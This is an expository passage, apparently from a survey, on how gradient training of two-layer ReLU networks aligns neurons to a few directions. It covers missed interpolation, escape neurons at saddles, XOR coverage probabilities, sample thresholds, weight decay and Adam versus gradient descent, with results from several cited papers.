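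Adding neurons doesn't help, because the time they take to turn is bounded. A positive-output neuron at the edge of the dead region is active on one outer point and almost perpendicular to its target direction, where turning is fastest. Every live positive-output neuron is within one degree of (0, 1) by about t = 11.3, however many there are. The fastest-growing neurons have grown about 2,700-fold by then, so a network whose total initial size is well below 1/2,700 is still close to zero.

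Boursier and Flammarion's theorem applies to gradient flow when every neuron starts with |a| ≥ |w|. If the initialization scale is below a threshold that doesn't depend on the width, the trained network gives the least-squares prediction at all three points. In general, the bundle must turn from Σ y_k x_k to the least-squares direction while it grows, and Boursier and Flammarion prove that it stays together and active on every point.

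Earlier theorems guarantee that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss if their neurons cover all directions. They assume a differentiable activation or infinitely many data points, which ensures that some neurons always remain in each direction. With a ReLU and finite data, early alignment can leave whole regions of directions without neurons, so this example doesn't contradict the theorems. Very wide networks with a leaky ReLU reach zero loss on the example, because no neuron is ever fully dead and some turn arbitrarily slowly. For any fixed width, training still fails if the initial weights are small enough.

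Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures on many datasets with at least as many points as dimensions. If the number of extremal directions stops growing as the number of points increases, the network behaves like a small one and can't fit all the points. In one of their experiments, the data needed eight neurons, but the trained network was equivalent to one with five and seemed to be the best fit that five neurons allow.

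### Which neurons can leave a stationary point

Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, give a test for whether a stuck network is at a local minimum or at a saddle. They call a point stationary if no small move lowers the squared loss to first order, counting moves across the boundaries where the ReLU has a kink. For a network with one output, an escape neuron at such a point has two properties:

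- Its output weight is zero.
- Some arbitrarily small sideways shift of its weight vector w makes w·D nonzero.

After the shift, giving the neuron a small output weight with the sign of w·D lowers the loss. This decrease is the product of two small changes, so it is quadratic in the size of the move. Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point is a local minimum exactly when it has no escape neuron. With several outputs, a stationary point without escape neurons is still a local minimum, but some local minima can have escape neurons.

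In the three-point example, the starting weights affect whether training gets stuck at a local minimum or a saddle. If every neuron starts with |a| > |w|, the conserved difference a² − |w|² keeps every output weight away from zero, so there is no escape neuron and training ends at a local minimum. From a balanced start, where |a| = |w|, some neurons with negative output weights can shrink to zero. A zero neuron is an escape neuron because a kink between the points would lower the loss, so the network is then at a saddle. It still can't leave, because only a positive output weight would lower the loss and a balanced neuron's output weight can't change sign.

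The result also implies that, on finite data, a network can leave a saddle and end a plateau only through neurons whose output weights are zero there. When training starts from tiny weights, these are the neurons that are still small. In the study of two neurons on Gaussian inputs, two large neurons left a saddle by splitting apart. But on a finite dataset, a small enough split generally leaves both neurons with the same activation pattern, so their sum is still one linear function and the loss doesn't fall.

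### A threshold in the number of samples

A larger dataset can make the extremal directions fewer. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study labels of the form y = β*·x + noise. Suppose that x and −x are equally likely. Any neuron is active on exactly one of the two, and both contribute the same matrix xxᵀ, so the average pull on the neuron is

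D = ½ E[xxᵀ] β*

whatever its direction. With infinitely many samples there are thus only two extremal directions, along D and −D. With n samples, D differs from this average by at most order √(d log n / n), uniformly over all directions. The extremal directions therefore gather around the two limits once n is somewhat larger than d.

The main theorem follows training to the end. If n exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d and the starting scale is below a threshold of order 1/d, the network converges to

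h(x) = max(0, β₊·x) − max(0, −β₋·x)

where β₊ is the ordinary least-squares fit to the samples with β*·x ≥ 0 and β₋ is the fit to the rest. This holds for every width, with probability 1 − O(d²/n + 2^−m). The result is nearly a linear function and leaves the noise unfitted. The starting scale doesn't have to shrink as n grows, unlike in the theorems for orthogonal data.

The proof needs inputs that are never close to perpendicular to β*, a covariance close to the identity, and output weights at least twice as long as the input weight vectors at the start. Gaussian inputs violate the first of these conditions. Boursier and Flammarion ran their experiments without it, training 10,000 neurons by stochastic gradient descent for eight million steps on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, with noise variance 0.09. Up to about 3,000 samples, the network fitted every label and had a much larger test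 error than least squares. Beyond that, it stopped fitting them, and its test error fell close to the noise level. The weight vectors show the change too:

| Samples | Fits all labels? | Neurons with a cosine above 0.9 with the least-squares vector, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | yes | 31% |
| 5,000 | no | 91% |

The evidence on the exponent of d is weaker, and two values of d are too few to determine it. In ten dimensions, the network stopped fitting all labels at around 10,000 samples but came close to least squares only at around 80,000. Scaling the five-dimensional threshold of 3,000 samples in proportion to d³ log d gives about 34,000, which lies between the two.

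A rival explanation is that the step size is too large for gradient descent to settle at a zero-loss solution. But when training at 8,000 samples was restarted from its end point and the step size was gradually lowered from 0.01 to about 10^−8, the training loss stayed near 0.082, so this instability can't be the whole reason here. Training from scratch with a step size ten times smaller also ended at the least-squares solution.

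Fitting was harder with GeLU, a smooth activation common in language models, than with ReLU, and the network already failed to reach zero loss at 500 samples. Infinitely wide networks with smooth activations should reach zero loss, but 10,000 neurons were evidently too few. Training with Adam gave similar results.

### Kinks that never reach the data

A network can also miss zero loss without any early alignment, if its neurons start out pointing in too few directions. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, analysed one-dimensional inputs with a very common initialization, in which the weights are random and of ordinary size and all biases are zero. If we treat the bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, every neuron starts out pointing along (1, 0) or (−1, 0). All kinks then lie at x = 0, so the network is a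 straight line on each side of zero. It can fit more complicated data only if some kinks move past data points.

Their example has six (input, label) points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). Six neurons are enough to fit them. But on each side of zero, the labels sum to zero and so do the products of input and label, so the best-fitting straight line on each side is the zero function. When the network outputs zero everywhere, every neuron has D = 0, but no label is fitted and the loss is 1.

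A random start gives the lines other slopes, and the kinks could reach data points while training corrects those slopes. But in a wide network the output weights start much smaller than the hidden weights, so they have larger gradients and correct the slopes quickly. Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that each hidden weight and bias then moves by only about m^(−3/2). The kink that moves most belongs to a neuron with a hidden weight of order 1/m, so it moves by about 1/√m. For any exponent γ below 1/2, the probability that any kink ever reaches a data point is at most of order m^(−γ).

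Extra width thus makes reaching zero loss less likely. Training is in the lazy regime and fails because the tangent kernel has rank four, so it can correct only a slope and an intercept on each side of zero. The argument assumes a small step size, no data near zero, and best-fit lines with intercepts close to zero. Adding three suitable points to any one-dimensional dataset without a point at zero makes it meet the conditions on the data.

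In 10,000 simulated runs per setting, the probability that a kink crossed a sample fell roughly as 1/√m under gradient descent and under stochastic gradient descent with early stopping. The probability fell similarly in two dimensions, for 33 points on 11 rays from the origin, but kinks crossed samples more often there.

Random initial biases scatter the kinks, and a wide enough network can then reach zero loss while barely moving them. The cause of the failure is therefore easy to remove in this case, though Holzmüller and Steinwart point out that fitting the samples doesn't ensure good predictions elsewhere.

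### Failure or benefit

Training from small initial weights fits a flat line to the labels 1, 0.1 and 1 at the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9, whether the true function is constant with noisy labels or V-shaped. If it is constant, the flat line predicts better than the V-shaped exact fit. If it is V-shaped, the flat line is wrong near zero, and adding neurons won't fix it.

Boursier and Flammarion first presented missed interpolation mainly as a drawback of early alignment, though they suggested that the resulting fits might still predict well. Their later work supports this suggestion for noisy linear data. Without noise, β₊ and β₋ would both equal β* and the loss would reach zero, so the noise is the only part of the data the network doesn't fit. In a fixed dimension d, the error of least squares above the noise level falls like d/n, but for networks that fit all the noise, this excess error doesn't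 vanish as n grows.

The benefit has been proved only for cases where linear regression would do just as well. Boursier and Flammarion also tried labels from a teacher with five ReLU neurons. The test error again came close to the noise level once the network stopped fitting every label, but the change was more gradual. Other researchers have seen diffusion models and in-context learning move from memorising to generalising as the amount of training data grows. It is unknown whether early alignment causes this.

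Holzmüller and Steinwart describe the opposite case, in which the network misses the signal itself. For a large class of one-dimensional distributions, including some with smooth target functions, the error stays bounded away from the best possible however many samples there are, as long as the width grows more slowly than the number of samples.

A positive training loss is harmless only if the surviving directions can represent the true function. One can't tell this from the training loss alone without knowing the noise level. The noise level was known in the five-dimensional experiment, where the loss of 0.082 was close to the noise level of 0.09. When it isn't known, training again from larger weights or with random biases is a practical test. If the error on new data drops, the first network had missed part of the true function and not just the noise.

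## Data that need more than two directions

The XOR (exclusive or) dataset has four points and needs more than two directions. The points e1 = (1, 0) and −e1 have label +1, and the points e2 = (0, 1) and −e2 have label −1.

### Why XOR needs four neurons

Without a bias, no neuron is active on both x and −x, because w·(−x) = −w·x. No direction therefore separates the XOR labels, and at best a neuron is active on one point of a class and on no point of the other. A network needs two neurons with positive output weights to fit e1 and −e1, and two with negative output weights to fit e2 and −e2. With biases, three neurons are enough, because for an input (p, q) the function 2 max(0, p) + 2 max(0, −p) − max(0, 1) equals 1 at ±e1 and −1 at ±e2.

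For the squared and exponential losses, the function G that governs early alignment has a simple form. For a unit vector u = (p, q),

G(u) = ¼ (|p| − |q|)

It has two peaks, at e1 and −e1, and two valleys, at e2 and −e2. These are the four extremal directions, and each lies on a boundary between activation patterns. A positive-output neuron that starts between e1 and e2 is active on both points, so D = (1, −1)/4 and the neuron turns clockwise towards −45°. It stops turning at e1, because beyond e1 it would become active on −e2, which would push it back. It then stays at e1 and grows at the rate 1/4.

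On XOR, each neuron turns toward a direction beyond the one where it stops, so it doesn't slow down as it arrives. Every neuron reaches its direction within a time of 5.0, and by then the fastest ones have grown only about 3.5-fold. On the three points in the plane, the fastest neuron had grown about 1,700-fold before a slow one finished turning. Alignment therefore needs a much shorter plateau to finish on XOR.

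After alignment each neuron is active on a single point, so the four groups no longer affect one another. Under the squared loss, a group's output p on its own point follows dp/dt = p(1 − p)/2. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, saw this separation in a simulation on XOR-like data. The loss curve of the ReLU network overlapped with those of four linear networks, each trained on one of the points.

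The resulting network is also the minimum-norm interpolator. By the argument used for orthogonal data, with 4G in place of F, the sum of |a_j||w_j| is at least 4, and it equals 4 only if every nonzero neuron points along one of the four directions. By the same argument, the largest possible normalised margin is 1/8, and a network trained with the logistic loss approaches it. The loss function therefore doesn't affect the final directions on XOR.

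### The chance of covering all four

A neuron's starting weights determine which of the four directions it takes. A positive-output neuron goes to e1 or −e1, depending on the sign of w·e1, and a negative-output neuron goes to e2 or −e2, depending on the sign of w·e2. With random weights, each direction has probability 1/4. The four points surround the origin, so no neuron dies.

Counting the ways to miss one, two or three directions gives the probability that m neurons cover all four:

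1 − 4(3/4)^m + 6(1/2)^m − 4(1/4)^m

When training starts from small random weights, the probability that every needed direction gets a neuron is 9 percent for 4 neurons, 78 percent for 10 and 99 percent for 20, even though 4 neurons are enough to represent the solution. If a direction has no neuron, the output on that point stays at zero, and the squared loss can't fall below 1/8 for each missing point. The neurons of the other class can't reduce this loss because they sit on the boundary of the missing point, and its error pushes them back whenever they become active on it.

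### XOR with many irrelevant inputs

In two dimensions every neuron soon finds a useful direction. Finding one is harder when the label depends on only two of many coordinates. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied inputs with d random-sign coordinates and label −x_i x_j for two fixed coordinates i and j. In those two coordinates, the data are the four-point XOR rotated by 45° and enlarged. Glasgow proved that stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, training both layers together, brings the error on new inputs close to zero with a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

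The proof divides training into two phases. While the weights are small, the neurons turn independently of one another, and some reach the useful directions. Afterwards, training maintains these directions and keeps them in balance. Only a small fraction of the neurons has to reach a useful direction, because the output weights of these neurons grow along with their input weights and amplify their contribution.

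With random signs, every input lies at the same distance from the boundary between the classes. Braun and Imaizumi removed this margin in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) by using Gaussian inputs with the label −sgn(x_1 x_2). These inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and about 15 percent lie within 0.1 of it.

A random starting direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along a useful direction. G is almost flat there, because a neuron perpendicular to the two relevant coordinates has G = 0 and gradient descent does not turn it. Braun and Imaizumi show that the useful component grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.254η per step of size η, while the perpendicular component in the same plane stays small. For d = 600, the useful component must grow about 24-fold before it matters, which takes roughly 1,300 steps of size 0.01. The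 search time grows like log d.

The neurons form four blocks, defined as on the four points by the sign of the output weight and the side on which the neuron starts. Neurons within a block grow at different speeds, so an analysis of single neurons doesn't give the network's output. The average over a block is easier to control. The distribution of neurons in one block is a rotated copy of the distribution in any other, so with enough neurons and large enough batches the four averages stay nearly equal.

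The theorem requires starting weights of size θ = (log d)^−C for a large constant C, a step size of order θ, fresh batches of at least d/θ samples, and a width polynomial in d. It bounds the expected loss on a new input by a constant times 1/√(log log d). Raising d from a thousand to a million lowers 1/√(log log d) only from 0.72 to 0.62. The classification result is stronger. Any input whose two relevant coordinates both exceed a fixed ε in absolute value gets the right label with a probability that tends to 1 as d grows.

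In a simulation with 600 dimensions and 400 neurons, the weights turned to the four directions, and the blocks grew at similar speeds. Other input distributions also worked if they were symmetric with respect to the four directions. With unequal variances, the network still learned the boundary, but the neurons moved in a less orderly way. Flipping 5 percent of the labels clearly reduced accuracy on new data.

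### Neurons racing to grow

Neurons that turn toward the same direction reach it at different times, and the ones that reach it early grow first. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, argues that this explains lottery tickets. A lottery ticket is a small part of a large network that, trained alone from its original starting weights, performs about as well as the whole network.

The argument starts from early alignment. A neuron grows faster as it gets closer to its target, because its growth rate is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. The neurons that grow first reduce the error, which slows the growth of the others in the group.

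Pinson treats the angles as nearly constant and concludes that a small initial advantage grows exponentially. The exact solution for a fixed activation pattern is less dramatic, because the slower neuron keeps turning and eventually grows at the same rate. If two balanced neurons of equal length start at angles φ_1 and φ_2 from their target, the ratio of their lengths levels off at

(1 + cos φ_1)/(1 + cos φ_2)

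For starting angles of 60° and 120° this ratio is 3, so the first neuron contributes 9 times as much to the output. On the four XOR points, where activation patterns change, neurons that start at equal length end with lengths that differ by at most a factor of 3.5. With Gaussian inputs in many dimensions, a neuron whose useful component starts twice as long leaves the flat region earlier and ends about 1.6 times as long. Larger differences are possible if the loss falls before the slower neurons have finished turning.

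Pinson's experiments use a network with biases and two outputs. On XOR-like data whose four clusters lie at different distances from the origin, the loss fell in four drops, and a group of neurons finished aligning just before each one. This agrees with the equations, since a group that fits a point at distance r from the origin grows at a rate proportional to r. With 500 neurons on XOR data, the neurons aligned visibly less when the starting weights were larger.

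A harder test used greyscale images from CIFAR-10. One class contained aeroplanes and cats, and the other cars and birds. Pinson trained 250 neurons on 200 images in two of the settings and on 2,000 in the third:

| Images | Starting weights | Initial plateau in the loss? | Can neurons be merged without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | very small | yes | yes, to 150, raising the loss by 0.1% |
| 200 | standard deviation 0.01 | no | no |
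| 2,000 | standard deviation 0.01 | not reported | no |

In all three settings, a neuron's angle to its target early in training helped predict its final size. With the very small initial weights, the angles at initialization predicted final size well, and the angles after 500 steps, before the loss fell, predicted it better.

The merged network still has 150 neurons for 200 images, far more than the two or four directions in the solvable examples. This is partly because Pinson merged only neurons with a cosine of at least 0.999, or within about 2.6° of each other. Pinson also warns against removing small neurons early, because groups that fit weaker parts of the data grow later and target directions can change once the loss begins to fall.

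### Symmetric inputs with opposite labels

XOR is symmetric: if x is in the dataset, then so is −x, with the same label. Reversing the label of −x changes the outcome completely. Zhang and colleagues start from the identity

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

which splits any network with one hidden layer and no biases into a linear function and a function that takes the same value at x and −x. On XOR the average of y_k x_k is zero, so the linear part has nothing to learn, and the second part does all the work. When −x always has the opposite label, the linear part is the only useful one.

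In that case Zhang and colleagues prove that the ReLU network computes the same function as a two-layer linear network trained for half as long. The ReLU network's weights are √2 times as large. The theorem covers the squared and logistic losses and assumes that all neurons start balanced and along a single line, and that the positive and negative output weights have equal sums of squares. Small random weights in a wide network come close to meeting these assumptions after early alignment, and in simulations the weights differed from the prediction by less than 0.3 percent. All neurons end up along one line, half of them in each direction. With the squared loss, the network ends at the least-squares solution. With the logistic loss and linearly separable data, it ends at the max-margin classifier, as Lyu and colleagues had proved for the leaky ReLU.

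A linear function may not be enough to classify the data. Take three unit vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, all with label +1. Three ReLU neurons fit them, one along each vector. Now add the three opposite vectors with label −1. To classify all six points, a network h must be positive at each original point and negative at its opposite, so h(x) − h(−x) must be positive at all three original points. For any network with one hidden layer and no biases, this difference is a linear function of x. But the three points add up to zero, so no linear function is positive at all of them, and no such network, however wide, can classify the six points. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding mirrored examples, which Lyu and colleagues used as data augmentation, can thus make a learnable task unlearnable. Biases or another layer remove this limitation.

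### Labels that change sign along a line

With biases, even one-dimensional inputs can require any number of directions, because the labels can change sign many times along the line. Suppose the labels are the signs of a teacher network's outputs, and the teacher has r neurons, so the labels change sign at most r times. In *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) asked how many straight pieces the trained function has.

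Safran and colleagues proved that, for any width and initialization, once the average logistic or exponential loss falls below 1/n, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces. The proof uses only the KKT conditions of the margin problem, which allow at most a constant number of kinks on each stretch of the line where the labels don't change. There are at most r + 1 such stretches. Any network that labels the data correctly needs a number of pieces that grows with r, so the bound is optimal up to a constant factor. The constants are loose because they preferred a simple proof.

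A second theorem guarantees that training gets below the threshold. When inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and their labels change at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the theorem requires about 89,000 neurons for a 90 percent probability of success. The limiting function then has at most 163 pieces. The number of examples needed for accurate predictions grows with r but not with the width.

This collapse happens late in training, unlike the one on XOR. The theorem requires the hidden weights to start very large and the output weights very small, so that the kinks barely move until the loss is below 1/n. With 100 examples in the case above, the initial hidden weights need a standard deviation of more than 10^11. The influence of large starting weights fades only logarithmically, so no real run that starts this way would come near the limit. The bound on the number of pieces also holds for smaller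 starting weights, provided that the loss falls below 1/n.

Reaching it requires some extra width. For a teacher with r neurons, Safran and colleagues construct data on which a network with fewer than about 1.3r neurons fails with probability at least 1/4, however many examples it is trained on.

### Noise and weight decay

These results all concern plain gradient descent or its stochastic version, without a penalty on the weights. With weight decay, the number of directions becomes finite for a simpler reason. If the penalty has strength λ_0 and the network has stopped moving, then

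λ_0 w_j = a_j D_j

Each nonzero neuron is therefore parallel to its D, which depends only on the activation pattern, so neurons that share a pattern lie along a single line, whatever their starting weights were.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) turns this into a result about where training ends. It covers stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss, with weight decay and a little added noise. As the width goes to infinity and the noise then goes to zero, the neurons collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a straight cut (a line, plane or hyperplane) can divide the training inputs into two groups, counting the cut that leaves them all on one side. The labels and inputs can be arbitrary, as long as no input is repeated, and the starting weights need not be small or balanced. The noise makes the end point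 independent of the start, so the chance of missing a direction disappears in this limit.

For the four XOR points, P is 7, because a line can divide them in all eight possible ways except the XOR division. The bound is 13 directions, although four neurons can fit the points even without biases. For nine points in the plane with no three on a line, the bound is 73. For 50 points in general position in ten dimensions, it is about 2 × 10^10, more than the number of neurons any network of this kind would have. Liang and colleagues suspect that the bound can be improved.

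They also show that no two directions give the same list of active, inactive and boundary points. The region of any activation pattern, including its edge, contains at most two directions, and if it contains two, both lie on the edge. For example, in XOR without biases, each quadrant has two directions on its edges.

In one experiment, 1,000 neurons learned nine points in the plane over two million steps. The surviving neurons formed clusters in which no two directions differed by more than 0.045°. The run had no added noise and started from weights of order 0.001, so early alignment may also have contributed. Weight decay alone would have been strong enough to erase the initial weights, because any part of a weight that the data don't renew shrinks by a factor of about 10^17 over the whole run.

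The theorem doesn't estimate how long training takes, and it doesn't cover training to zero loss, because weight decay keeps the trained function from fitting the labels exactly. A stronger penalty makes the function flatter. Weight decay also moves the kinks. For two inputs at −10 and 10 with the same label, any kinks lie at −0.1 and 0.1, far from the data.

### Adam and gradient descent

The choice of optimiser can change the number of directions the neurons take on the same data. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on three clusters of points in the plane. The negative cluster lies on the left half of the horizontal axis, and two positive clusters lie on the right, one above the axis and one below. The most accurate boundary is bent, but a vertical line separates the classes almost as well.

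The theorems assume Gaussian clusters with equal spread in all directions, infinitely many samples, fixed output weights of ±1, and a loss equal to −y h(x). With this loss the errors never change, so the theorems in effect describe early alignment continuing forever. Under gradient flow, every positive-output neuron turns to (1, 0) and every negative-output neuron to (−1, 0). The network's output then depends only on the first coordinate, and its decision boundary is a straight line.

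For Adam, the main theorem covers signGD, the version without averaging over past steps. SignGD moves every weight by the same amount in each step, using only the sign of the gradient. A positive-output neuron that starts above the axis is pulled in the positive direction in both coordinates, so it moves along (1, 1). One that starts below moves along (1, −1). Negative-output neurons alternate between steps along (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so they move along (−1, 0) on average. The network ends with three directions and a bent boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the clusters, a bent boundary of this kind makes fewer errors than the straight one.

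The diagonals come from the coordinate system, not from the positions of the clusters. Suppose the clusters are tight, the positive ones are less than 90° apart, and we rotate all the data by 45°. The pull on every positive-output neuron then has two positive coordinates, so signGD sends all of these neurons along (1, 1), which is now the middle of the positive class. It now finds two directions, the same as gradient descent. Gradient descent can also find more than two directions, because G has a peak at each positive cluster as well as one in the middle when those clusters are tight and more than 90° apart.

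In experiments with 5,000 samples, the logistic loss and Adam with its usual kind of averaging, the boundaries looked much as the theory predicts. The gain in accuracy was small, at 0.32 percentage points. Adam did much better when the simple feature was misleading. In one test, the images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and the images of 1 and 2 had a green one. Vasudeva and colleagues then swapped the colours in the test images:

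| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Agreement with a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The network trained with SGD relied more on the patch than the one trained with Adam. Adam also did better on several larger image and text datasets with misleading features. A simple solution can predict more accurately when the new data resemble the training data, so Vasudeva and colleagues don't conclude that more directions are always better.
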